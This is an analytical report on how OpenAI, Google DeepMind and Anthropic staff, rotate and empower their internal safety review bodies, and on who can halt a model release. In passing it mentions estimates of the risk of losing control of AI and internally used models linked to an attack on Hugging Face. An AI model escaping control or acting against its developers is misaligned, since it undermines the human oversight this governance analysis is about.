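The SSC is the only one of these bodies whose membership outsiders can follow from its creation. OpenAI (2024) announced on 28 May that its board had formed the committee, shortly after the company started training its next frontier model. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman (chief executive of OpenAI).

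Five employees also joined: chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the heads of Preparedness (Aleksander Madry), safety systems (Lilian Weng), alignment science (John Schulman) and security (Matt Knight). Counting Altman, six of the nine members worked for OpenAI. The company planned to consult outsiders, including John Carlin and former cybersecurity official Rob Joyce, but did not make them members.

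OpenAI had recently dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Taylor chaired the committee, so Fortune (2024) overstated Altman's formal role when it presented the committee as a replacement safety team under his leadership. A committee that makes recommendations to a board also can't do the work of a research team. But Altman was on the committee, and its first task was to evaluate the safety processes of the company he ran.

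The employees had a similar difficulty. Madry could explain better than any outside director how the Preparedness team tested models, but he would also be judging his own team's work. That trade-off may have been reasonable for a 90-day review of how to improve the processes, but it would have been harder to defend in a permanent body meant to check management.

The membership began to change almost immediately. On 13 June, OpenAI (2024) appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general with a background in cybersecurity, to the board and the committee. Zico Kolter joined both in August. OpenAI described him as a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI safety and on how well machine-learning systems withstand attempts to make them fail. Altman remained a member. Two of the five employees had left the posts that earned them their seats. OpenAI moved Madry to other research in July, and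 Schulman left for Anthropic in August.

On 16 September, OpenAI published the results of the 90-day review in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The committee had recommended independent governance for safety and security, and OpenAI adopted the recommendation by making the SSC an independent board committee, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer listed. Altman had been on the committee that recommended this change, and Fortune (2024) treated his departure as the main news.

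The new members had varied experience. Kolter understood the technical evidence, Nakasone knew about security, and Seligman had been general counsel of Sony Corporation. D'Angelo had already shown that he would oppose the chief executive. He was one of the directors who removed Altman in November 2023, and he stayed on the board when Altman returned. He also had a commercial connection to the industry as chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site that runs Poe, a service that gives customers access to chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors.

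OpenAI made the committee more independent of management when it removed the employees, but the committee now relies more on management for information. The company's leaders brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. OpenAI also promised regular contact with representatives of its safety and security teams, so members may hear about problems that the leaders left out or didn't know about. How useful this contact is depends on who selects the representatives and whether they can speak without their managers present.

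The committee still had four members in November 2025, when Fortune (2025) published an Associated Press interview with Kolter. He said its concerns went well beyond human extinction to the whole range of safety and security issues that arise when many people use an AI system. That is a lot for four part-time members to follow, and only Kolter was a machine-learning researcher.

OpenAI had reorganised its ownership the month before. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, now controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and the SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board. The committee is therefore outside the business it oversees, but not fully separate from it, because the Foundation also holds a large stake that could lose value if a product is delayed or restricted. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

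In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC, giving the committee a second technical specialist alongside Kolter, who would remain chair. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and evaluated frontier models for the US government.

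Christiano can vote on the board of the nonprofit, which controls the company, but the Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. The Foundation did not list the committee's other members, so the committee has five members only if D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman have all stayed.

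Christiano has unusually wide connections. He was one of Anthropic's first five trustees, and when he joined the SSC he was still a senior technical adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In that job he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and anything else to do with OpenAI, which deals with the risk that he might favour the company. But the Foundation did not say in its announcement what he should do on the committee with confidential knowledge of OpenAI's rivals.

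Although Christiano is a former OpenAI employee, his statement on joining the board gives some reason to expect independent judgement from him. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put this risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three years, and said the figures reflected his beliefs and did not come from a precise model. He also said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify from outside.

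A director who says this in public will probably find it easier to argue for a delay in private. But he is one member of a committee, and it is unclear how often the other members will agree with him. OpenAI appointed him knowing his opinions, which shows that the Foundation was willing to include a critic of the industry.

### Google's reorganisation

In September 2026, Google moved the staff who produce much of the safety evidence from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, but announced no change to the RSC itself. According to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), the move involved roughly 90 people who assess the risks of Gemini, including whether it could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

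DIGITIMES reported that, besides the loss of independence, staff feared the team would miss cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* added a concern about access, which may be the most practical of these worries. A safety team in the same organisation as the developers can hear about a planned model early and ask for a version to test. If the team now has to make a formal request to another part of Google, it may receive the model later and have less time to change anything before launch.

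Darth Sahara, drawing on reporting by the business news site Quartz, writes that Helen King gave the staff assurances about the move. King co-chairs the RSC, so her assurances carry some weight, but assurances are most useful with specific guarantees, such as a minimum time with each model before its release.

There is a reasonable argument for moving the responsibility team out of the laboratory that builds Gemini. The team's staff may find it easier to criticise a model if its developers have no say over their careers, and auditors in other industries often report to someone other than the managers whose work they check. But the team moved to a lobbying organisation, whose leaders have their own reasons to prefer findings that will reassure governments. A separate risk organisation reporting to Alphabet's board would have been independent of both the developers and the lobbyists, though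 it might have found it even harder to get access to the models.

The RSC seems to have survived the move. In late November 2026, more than two months later, Google DeepMind's website still described it as a longstanding review group led by Ibrahim and King. But the page is undated, so the description may be old. It is also unclear whether King moved with the responsibility team. If she did, one of the RSC's co-chairs now works outside DeepMind, and the council may depend on another part of Google for its assessments.

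### Senior leaders or specialists

*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, considers several questions about membership, including how members join, how many there should be and what they should know. The answers affect one another. A small group of executives can meet at short notice, but may have nobody who understands how a model could help with virology. Adding a specialist for every major risk would fill this gap but make the group slower and harder to assemble.

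Companies mostly prefer senior people for these bodies. A finding that a safeguard is too weak has to be weighed against a launch date, and a chief operating officer can move the date or assign more engineers to the safeguard, while a biosecurity specialist would have to persuade someone else to do either.

Executives have less time to read the evidence, though. Suppose staff conclude that a model is safe because expert testers failed to get past its refusals. A specialist would ask how many testers there were, how long they tried and whether they knew the latest methods, all of which affect how strong the conclusion is. An executive who reads a short summary might see only that the tests found no problem. A council such as the RSC can reduce this weakness by having the specialists present their evidence in person and letting them say where they disagree with the summary, but Google DeepMind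 has not said whether the RSC does this.

### Product leaders or safety staff

The heads of product and research know what a safeguard will cost and how long it will take to build. If they are present when the group asks for one, they can't later claim that the request was impossible. They may also know about changes to a model that the safety staff have not heard about. But a product leader's success usually depends on launching products, and even an honest person in that position may give reassuring evidence too much weight.

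Safety staff have less reason to favour a launch, but they work for the same company, which can reorganise or dismiss them. OpenAI has broken up several of its safety teams. The Next Web lists the Superalignment team in May 2024, the AGI Readiness team that October after its leader resigned, and the Mission Alignment team in February 2026. When Leike left, he complained that safety had come second to "shiny products". The same article reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, has left, and quotes the promise of a "more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Such a role would be an advantage of putting safety staff closer to the researchers, since early advice is easier to follow, but it would also make the staff partly responsible for the model they later have to judge.

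By August 2026 Saachi Jain was OpenAI's head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a spokesperson's statement that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to her. The article argues that no single team had an overview of all the risks any more. If so, the Safety Advisory Group has more need of a member who can compare evidence across risks, and Jain would be an obvious choice, but no public information shows whether she is a member.

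The open letter from October 2026 gives a harsher view of safety staff's job security. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, had all worked on safety at the company. They wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns openly or work with outside safety organisations. This is one side of a dispute, and they say that different versions of events are circulating. Even if OpenAI had good reasons to dismiss them, employees who don't know those reasons may become more cautious about what they say. A review body made up of such employees could have the right expertise but raise too few objections.

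### Insiders or outsiders

In March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outside members who were to advise it on the ethics of AI and other technologies. Thousands of employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it. The case shows that a disputed appointment can end a group before it has reviewed anything, particularly if the company chooses the members by itself and explains its choices only afterwards.

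Appointing outsiders also creates practical problems. A frontier model's weaknesses are sensitive information, because a detailed account of how to get past its safeguards would help an attacker. Members from universities or other companies usually have other jobs and may have conflicts of interest. But their careers don't depend on the company's approval, and they may question assumptions that everyone inside shares.

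OpenAI currently lets outsiders examine the evidence but gives them no seats on the Safety Advisory Group, which weighs that evidence and recommends whether to release a model. Four organisations now work inside the company as assessors and can study its models and safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The published rules for the Safety Advisory Group cover neither, though OpenAI may have internal rules that do.

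Internal deployment makes the case for outside members stronger, because customers and independent researchers can't try a model that only employees use. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, alongside a technical team to handle the daily work. Since the board would not have to run the tests, it could include people with experience in law, security or public policy. The board would still need at least one member with enough technical knowledge to notice when the team's explanation doesn't make sense.

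### A committee or one officer

With a single officer, everyone knows whom to warn about a problem and whom to blame if nothing is done. A committee brings together more kinds of knowledge, and one careless or conflicted member does less damage. But each member may assume that someone else has read the difficult part of a report, and after a bad decision it can be hard to find out who supported it. OpenAI's arrangement has elements of both, since the Safety Advisory Group discusses the evidence but its chair can decide the group's position alone.

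Anthropic's choice of officer again raises the problem of combining research with safety. Kaplan's scientific background should help him see when an assessment is weak, and as a co-founder he is harder to ignore than a compliance manager. But as a co-founder and chief science officer, he also has a strong interest in the success of the company's models. In a committee, someone without that interest could argue with him before the group decided. At Anthropic, that role falls largely to the chief executive, who is also a co-founder.

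## Why membership rotates

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each provide for turnover in at least one of the bodies described so far. Google DeepMind has explained its arrangement least. In 2023, it described the RSC as "a rotating set" of senior leaders, "designed to be representative across teams and functions". It didn't give a term length or a reason for the rotation, or say whether former members can return.

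Rotation may also have ended since then. Google DeepMind doesn't mention it in the later description of the council on its website. The co-chairs may stay while the other members change, which would give the council some continuity.

### The published terms

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) stated that membership of the Safety Advisory Group "will rotate yearly". The chief executive or a delegate could reappoint members for continuity, while ensuring that the group still had "fresh and timely perspectives". OpenAI expected the chair to rotate too, but set no deadline.

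In the 2025 version, OpenAI replaced "rotate yearly" with "one year terms" and kept the language on reappointment. The leadership must reconsider each member every year, but the text sets no limit on reappointments, so the same person could serve indefinitely.

OpenAI also dropped a sentence from 2023 that had the leadership consult the board about appointments. Its list of key changes mentions neither edit. Removing the consultation may matter more, because a director who saw the proposed membership could have asked why a particular person was missing.

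These terms still applied in May 2026, when OpenAI referred readers of its governance framework to the appendix that contains them. OpenAI may drop them in the rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that Constantin reported in August.

Anthropic's trustees also serve one-year terms. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who worked on the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the short term ensures that trustees' peers re-evaluate them often. Before appointing a new trustee, the sitting trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views.

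Trustees can stay much longer than a year. When Tino Cuéllar joined the Trust, Anthropic announced that Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson had finished their terms. Both had been trustees since the Trust was founded, so it had evidently renewed their terms.

A trustee who wants another year therefore needs the support of fellow trustees, and not of the chief executive as at OpenAI.

Little is known about how long members serve elsewhere. Google (2026) describes the Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council but gives no term lengths for either. At Amazon, the people who receive safety reports presumably keep that role until they change jobs.

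| Body | Term | Reappointment | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | "Rotating" in 2023; length unknown | Unknown | None |
| Safety Advisory Group, members | One year | Yes, with no stated limit | Fresh perspectives, with reappointment for continuity |
| Safety Advisory Group, chair | Expected to rotate; no separate term | Unknown | None |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | One year | Yes | Frequent re-evaluation by peers |
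| Safety and Security Committee | None known | Unknown | None known |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | None known; a new officer took over in 2024 | Unknown | None known |
| Launch Review forum, AGI Safety Council and AGI Futures Council | None known | Unknown | None known |

### What rotation might achieve

The reasons below for rotating reviewers are inferences from how a council of busy colleagues is likely to work. No company has publicly given any of them, although Google DeepMind's mention of representation hints at one.

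Rotation can give more departments a voice, since 20 departments can take turns on a council with 12 seats. But a department's turn may come at the wrong time. The head of biosecurity might serve in a year when the hardest case concerns hacking, then leave the council before it reviews a model that can help design viruses. A company could avoid this by reserving a seat for biosecurity and changing only the person who fills it. Google DeepMind's description of the RSC fits either method.

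Rotation may also stop reviewers from growing too close to the teams they review. Someone who has approved a team's last five models may trust the report on the sixth too much, or may be reluctant to admit that an earlier approval was a mistake. A new member has not approved any of those models. But rotation limits only how long someone serves as a reviewer. A senior leader who joins the RSC has probably worked with the developers for years, and will go on working with them after leaving the council.

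One of the better arguments for rotating members seems to be that it spreads knowledge of the review process. Suppose a product leader sits on the council when it delays a model because nobody tested the safeguards in Arabic or Hindi. When she returns to her department, she can order those tests months before the next review. But she might also learn which arguments persuade reviewers and use them to get a weak report approved. A company probably still gains from having more leaders who understand the process, particularly if reviewers see the test results themselves.

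Finally, rotation spreads the work over more people. Reading a long technical report properly might take several days, and members have other jobs. But rotation also adds to the total work, because every newcomer has to learn how the tests work and what the council decided before. If learning this takes a week, replacing 12 members a year takes 12 weeks of senior leaders' time, while replacing four takes four weeks.

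### A council of twelve

The drawbacks of rotation depend heavily on how many members leave at once. In a hypothetical council of 12 people that reviews three models a year, if every member leaves after one year and nobody returns, each member takes part in three reviews and no one on the next year's council remembers the previous year's cases.

With staggered three-year terms, four seats change each year and each member takes part in nine reviews. At the start of any year, four members are new, four have seen three reviews and four have seen six. The newcomers can ask the other eight why the council accepted a particular safeguard last year.

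| | All terms end after one year | Staggered three-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| Seats that change each year | 12 | 4 |
| Reviews in a full term | 3 | 9 |
| Members who remember last year's cases | 0 | 8 |
| People who serve over three years | 36 | 20 |
| Annual rounds needed to replace a majority | 1 | 2 |

The one-year design spreads knowledge to more people, since 36 serve over three years instead of 20, though each learns less. Even with staggered terms, everyone who took part in a review will have left three years later, so the council still needs good written records.

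OpenAI's rules allow either pattern. If its leadership reappointed two-thirds of the Safety Advisory Group each year, the group would have about as much continuity as the staggered council. But every seat would be open every year, so continuity would depend on the leadership's choices. Under staggered terms, eight of the 12 members would be sure of their seats until at least the following year.

### What the companies could lose

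A company can limit the loss of memory by keeping written records. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, within limits for sensitive information. A new member can find out what the group decided, but will have a harder time learning from a summary that two members nearly objected, or that the group accepted a weak test only because a better one was due in a month.

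Reviewers often rely on earlier work. OpenAI expects that most releases may need few new safeguards, since it can reuse ones it has already tested. Rotation can help because a new member might notice a flaw in a safeguard that former members approved. But the new member might also assume that the former members examined the safeguard more carefully than they did.

Google DeepMind has a similar problem with its alert thresholds, which its staff may change. A reviewer who remembers the last two changes would probably question a third, while a newcomer might see only one reasonable adjustment.

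Standards can also drift, particularly when they are as loose as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize". Members who stay for several years can compare a new case with earlier ones, but if the whole group changes, nobody can do this from memory.

A one-year term also fits poorly with some of the group's duties. The group recommends longer-term changes and investments that OpenAI will need for future models, and many members may have left before anyone can tell whether the advice was good. A case can run past a term too, and someone who joined halfway through a review like that of Astra would have to reconstruct the reasons for the initial suspicion.

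Rotation can also affect how prepared members are for emergencies. In 2023, OpenAI planned for the group to call safety drills, at a recommended minimum of one a year, to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving situations. That would have suited yearly rotation, because each year's members would have practiced at least once. In 2025 the company kept the one-year terms but gave drills a lower priority, saying it preferred to test and assess its systems continuously. This may be a better way to find weaknesses in a model, but it gives a new committee less practice at making a decision overnight.

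Expertise may be the hardest thing to replace. Many people at a company can represent a product department, but perhaps only two or three can judge whether a laboratory study on viruses supports its conclusion. If one of them leaves the council, the successor may know much less. The council could keep the former member as an adviser, but an adviser can be absent when the council makes its recommendation.

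The most serious objection to short renewable terms is that they make it easier to remove critics. A chief executive who dismisses a member mid-term has to give at least that member a reason, and colleagues may ask for one as well. If the term expires, the executive can appoint someone else without giving a reason. At OpenAI the public would probably not notice, because the company doesn't publish the group's membership. There is no public evidence that this has happened. But the possibility could affect members' behaviour even if nobody loses a seat, since a member who wants another year has a reason to choose objections carefully.

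Longer terms without reappointment would remove that reason. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board, for example, serve eight years and can't be reappointed. A review body at an AI company would need much shorter terms, since people change jobs often and technical knowledge goes out of date quickly, but three years without renewal might be practical. The drawback is that the company would have to let good members go too. It could instead let the other members decide on reappointments, as Anthropic's trustees do, though a group that chooses its own members may come to prefer people who agree with it.

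### Evidence from auditors and loan officers

There seem to be no published studies of rotation on AI companies' review bodies. Company audits are a useful comparison, because auditors also have to judge the work of people they may come to know well. The United States requires the partner who leads a listed company's audit to step down from that role after five years. The European Union generally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years, although member states can allow extensions.

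Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied China, where partners also must rotate after five years. They had data on audit adjustments, the corrections auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. Outsiders normally see only the corrected accounts. Auditors required corrections more often in a departing partner's final year and in the new partner's first year.

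The first-year result fits the idea that a newcomer notices more. The final-year result needs a different explanation, because the departing partner was as familiar with the client as ever. One explanation is that partners become more careful when they know someone else is about to look at their work. More corrections don't always mean a better audit, since a new partner might insist on unnecessary ones, but they suggest that the auditors were more willing to challenge the client.

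Changing the whole audit firm looks more expensive. Cameran, Francis, Marra and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, examined Italy, where listed companies had to replace their audit firm after nine years. In its first year, the incoming firm worked 17 per cent more hours than normal and charged 16 per cent less, but it charged more than normal in later years. The outgoing firm charged 7 per cent more than normal in its last year, with no sign that it worked less. The companies' reported earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change of firm than in later years.

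These studies covered different countries and used different measures, so they can be compared only loosely. Still, the difference makes sense, because a new partner inherits the firm's files and can ask the staff who did last year's audit, while a new firm has to learn much more from scratch. Rotating members of the RSC or the Safety Advisory Group is more like changing the partner, if the technical staff and records stay in place. Replacing the reviewers in the same year that the company reorganises its safety teams is closer to changing the firm.

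Unlike a council of colleagues, auditors also work for a separate firm under detailed professional standards. A partner who rotates away from a client no longer depends on that client's goodwill, while a former member of the Safety Advisory Group still works for OpenAI. The five-year limit is much longer than OpenAI's term, and the law fixes it in advance, so the client's chief executive can't use it to keep a friendly partner. The Italian findings suggest that new reviewers need time to learn even with common standards. Review bodies have much less to guide them, which is a reason to doubt that one year is long enough.

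A study of loan officers comes closer to the relationship between colleagues. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) examined the Argentine lending business of a large American bank, where officers reported on whether corporate borrowers were likely to repay. A rule reassigned borrowers to a different officer after about three years. When officers expected to hand over a borrower soon, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. The study's explanation is that reporting a problem hurt an officer's career less than having a successor discover it.

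The effect could carry over to AI companies, but it concerned the people who wrote reports, whereas companies rotate the people who read them. An AI company might therefore gain more by rotating the staff who test a family of models, so that each tester knows someone else will soon repeat the work. It would have to do this carefully, because few people can run the most specialised tests.

Council members would feel similar pressure only if their successors reopened old decisions, and even then it would probably be weaker than at the bank. A loan officer's mistake becomes obvious when the borrower stops paying, but a council can approve a model with inadequate safeguards and see nothing go wrong for years because nobody has tried to misuse it.

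## Who takes the final decision and who can overrule it

OpenAI's chief executive can release a model even if the company's Safety Advisory Group finds the model's safeguards inadequate. At Anthropic, two executives must approve the company's assessment of the risks. At Google DeepMind, a forum approves releases. Some of the boards, committees and trustees above these decision-makers can reverse a decision, while others can only read about it or replace the people who made it.

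The table shows who holds which power over a model's release. The OpenAI entries come mainly from the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, which the company has been rewriting. Anthropic has two rows because it requires more approvals when it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers' models already create.

| Company | Recommends | Decides | Can overrule | Only informed |
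|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Responsibility and Safety Council | Launch Review forum | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board; the Safety and Security Committee, for releases | Employees, if they ask |
| Anthropic, usual case | Staff who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, through its authority over the chief executive | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
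| Anthropic, when rivals' risks are a major justification | Staff who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board and Trust | Any of the four can block | Employees |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | Research, product and review teams | Senior decision-makers | Unknown | Unknown |
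| Amazon | Unknown | Unclear; three senior officials receive the report | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Of the last four companies, Microsoft is the clearest about who decides. Under its 2025 framework, staff send the executive officers an assessment and a recommendation, and the officers make the final decision. Meta's leaders can approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Amazon's three officials presumably either decide or take the case to someone who does. It is unclear whether a risk owner at xAI can stop a launch.

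### Google's forum and councils

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum decides only about models. Google separately reviews the applications built on them, through its launch systems, a central group of expert reviewers and several forums for particular kinds of product. If Google wanted to put a new Gemini model into a service for teenagers, the forum would first have to approve the model, and other reviewers would then assess the service. Those reviewers could keep the model out of that service, but their decision would not undo the forum's approval or affect other products.

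The forum most likely has the power to accept or reject the RSC's recommendations on releases, but Google has not published any role for it in decisions about further development. If the RSC advised the laboratory to stop training a model, outsiders would not know who received the advice or whether they had to act on it.

It is also unclear whether the forum decides by vote, by consensus or by leaving the matter to its chair. Google DeepMind is part of Google, and no published rule prevents the heads of either from overruling the forum, so they could presumably stop a release it had approved or order one it had refused.

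The AGI Futures Council gives advice on topics including technical safety, international standards and how to spread the benefits of AGI widely, but has no known power over an individual model. Some of its members have power through their other jobs. For example, an Alphabet director on the council can take a concern from a meeting to Alphabet's board, which can give orders to Google's management.

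### OpenAI's chief executive and the Safety Advisory Group

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate makes "all final decisions", including whether to release a model and whether to accept the remaining risk. The company kept its 2023 rule that this person can decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and added that the group cannot "filibuster".

The group does have some power of its own, because it approves OpenAI's threat models. These describe how a particular ability could lead to severe harm, so they help determine where the thresholds lie. If the group approves a threat model in which a beginner uses AI to make a known virus, testers will look for that ability in later models, and the leadership will find it hard to dismiss a positive finding as irrelevant.

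But the leadership also controls the rules. The group makes recommendations on proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, and decisions on those changes follow the same route as decisions about models. A chief executive who disliked a threshold could therefore change it over the group's objections. OpenAI publishes the framework, so the public would probably notice the change, but might not learn that the group had objected.

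The sixth section of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, on the allocation of responsibility for managing risk, assigns legal duties to two of OpenAI's companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC must comply with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited must comply with the European code of practice. For details of who decides about deployment, the document refers readers to the appendix of the 2025 framework, which OpenAI called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when it published the new one.

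The section therefore adds little to what outsiders know about individual decisions. It also does not specify what would happen if the Irish company's directors and the chief executive disagreed about a severe risk. The directors could presumably refuse to offer a model in the European Union, since their company provides the models there. But a parent company can normally replace its subsidiary's directors, which may make them hesitate to refuse.

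OpenAI says that the SAG may review, and the SSC may oversee, the determinations it makes in its newer stage-by-stage reviews. Because the wording is "may", OpenAI is free to move a model from research to internal use without involving either body. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted the head of safety systems on why the model fell short, but did not report who had decided to hold it back.

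### Whether the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally has the power to halt a release, but OpenAI did not make this reasonably clear until October 2025. Under the 2023 framework, which predates the committee, only the full board could reverse the leadership's decision or order a different course.

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) stated that the committee, which became independent of management in September 2024, would oversee launches "along with the full board" and that this included the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. It did not explain whether the committee could use this authority alone. If the committee wanted a delay and the rest of the board did not, either side could have cited the wording in its favor.

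Five months later, OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) gave the power to delay a release to the committee and no longer mentioned the full board. In April 2025, OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework and divided the powers differently. The committee could look into the company's processes, review decisions and demand reports from the leadership, and the board could reverse a decision "where necessary". The revised framework did not mention the committee's power to delay a release.

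These texts can be reconciled, since a committee might be able to delay a release for a few weeks while only the full board could cancel it. But a chief executive who wanted to limit the committee's power could have cited whichever text gave it the least.

To restructure in October 2025, OpenAI needed California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, to accept its new corporate form. Under the terms they obtained, the committee can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee can therefore decide that the company's rules are too weak for a particular case, as well as check whether management followed them.

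The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, which carried the Associated Press interview with the committee's chair, reported that OpenAI promised to put decisions about safety and security ahead of financial considerations. It also reported that Kolter has no seat on the business's board but may attend all its meetings as an observer and see the information it receives about AI safety.

Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers that his committee already had. He described these powers more modestly than the article did, as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He may have been describing how the committee normally works, since a committee that can halt a release will rarely need to if managers take its requests seriously. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release.

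A power to stop a release does not cover models that the company is still training or using internally, such as those behind the attack on Hugging Face. The full board can reverse a wider range of decisions, but only those it knows about. In 2023, OpenAI promised to send the board the relevant documents without being asked. The 2025 text gives the SSC "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports, so the SSC may have to suspect that a report is worth demanding before it receives one.

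The restructuring also made it less clear which board can reverse a decision. OpenAI wrote the 2025 rule when one board governed the whole organisation. Now the nonprofit Foundation and the business each have a board, and OpenAI was still referring to the 2025 rule in May 2026 without explaining how it applies. The Foundation's board is more likely to have this power, because the SSC is one of its committees and the Foundation controls the business.

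The committee's control over the rules seems to have weakened. In 2024, OpenAI promised a safety framework with clear launch criteria, which the committee would approve. In 2026, OpenAI promised to present important changes to its governance framework to the committee "for oversight". The committee could still object, but it is no longer clear that a change needs its approval.

### Anthropic's two executives

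Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) again makes the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly responsible for the final decision. Staff draft the Risk Report and collect criticism of it from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The two executives then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about developing and releasing models.

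The policy appears to require both executives to agree, which would give the officer a veto over the chief executive. But Anthropic has not published a procedure for resolving disagreements between them. If the chief executive could replace the officer, the veto would be much weaker.

The board and the Trust learn of the decision "promptly" after the executives approve the report. Under the 2024 policy, the executives had to inform both bodies before deploying a model, which gave the two bodies at least a brief opportunity to object. The current policy does not require advance notice in ordinary cases.

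An exception applies if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision. Google DeepMind and OpenAI allow the same kind of argument about rivals' models. Suppose Anthropic concluded that its new model could help people make biological weapons, but that three competitors were already selling equally dangerous models. If Anthropic relied mainly on that comparison to justify going ahead, the board and the Trust would both have to approve the Risk Report.

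Anthropic introduced this rule in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, explains that this version also dropped the company's earlier implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. The additional approvals partly make up for this. The executives can still go ahead with a dangerous model because others are doing the same, but they need the agreement of people who have less to gain from the launch, particularly the trustees.

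In practice, the executives who approve the report will probably decide when the argument about rivals plays a "major role". They could avoid the extra approvals by concluding that the model is safe enough in absolute terms. They could do this without being dishonest, because the evidence is often ambiguous and people under pressure tend to prefer the reading that lets them proceed. The board and the Trust would still receive the report and the internal criticism, so they could see if the reasoning looked strained, but possibly only after the launch.

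Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than at each launch. If it releases a much more capable model between two reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. But the approval rule mentions only Risk Reports, so it is unclear whether the board and the Trust would have to approve the separate analysis.

Changing Anthropic's policy itself requires more support than at OpenAI. The chief executive and the officer can propose changes, but the board must approve them after consulting the Trust. The board can also get information without going through the officer, because staff can report suspected violations to someone else, and any complaint about the officer must go to at least one director. Anthropic updates the board on such reports every quarter.

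### The Trust's power to appoint directors

In most cases the trustees cannot veto a model. Their main power is to choose some of the directors, who choose and oversee the chief executive. The 2023 post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit* describes how the Trust can select and remove a share of the directors that grows over time to a majority. Anthropic expected in 2023 that the Trust would elect that majority by 2027.

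A veto would be much quicker than the power to appoint directors. If the trustees had a veto and thought a model was dangerous, they could block its release by withholding their consent. With only the power of appointment, they would have to persuade the directors to act, or replace the directors they had appointed and hope that the new ones agreed. The board could then order the chief executive to withdraw the model, or dismiss him if he refused. This might take weeks, and the model would be in use throughout. If someone obtained a weapon design from it in the first week, withdrawing the model later wouldn't undo that.

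Directors also have duties to the company as a whole, so a director the Trust appointed might study the same evidence as the trustees and disagree with them. This protects the company from trustees who panic, but it makes the Trust's influence over any single launch uncertain.

The power to appoint directors is also broader than a veto because it covers every decision a board can make, including budgets, executive pay and who runs the company. A chief executive who expects the trustees to control a majority of the board may take their concerns seriously long before they replace anyone. If this works well, outsiders will see nothing happen, so they will struggle to tell a strong Trust from a powerless one.

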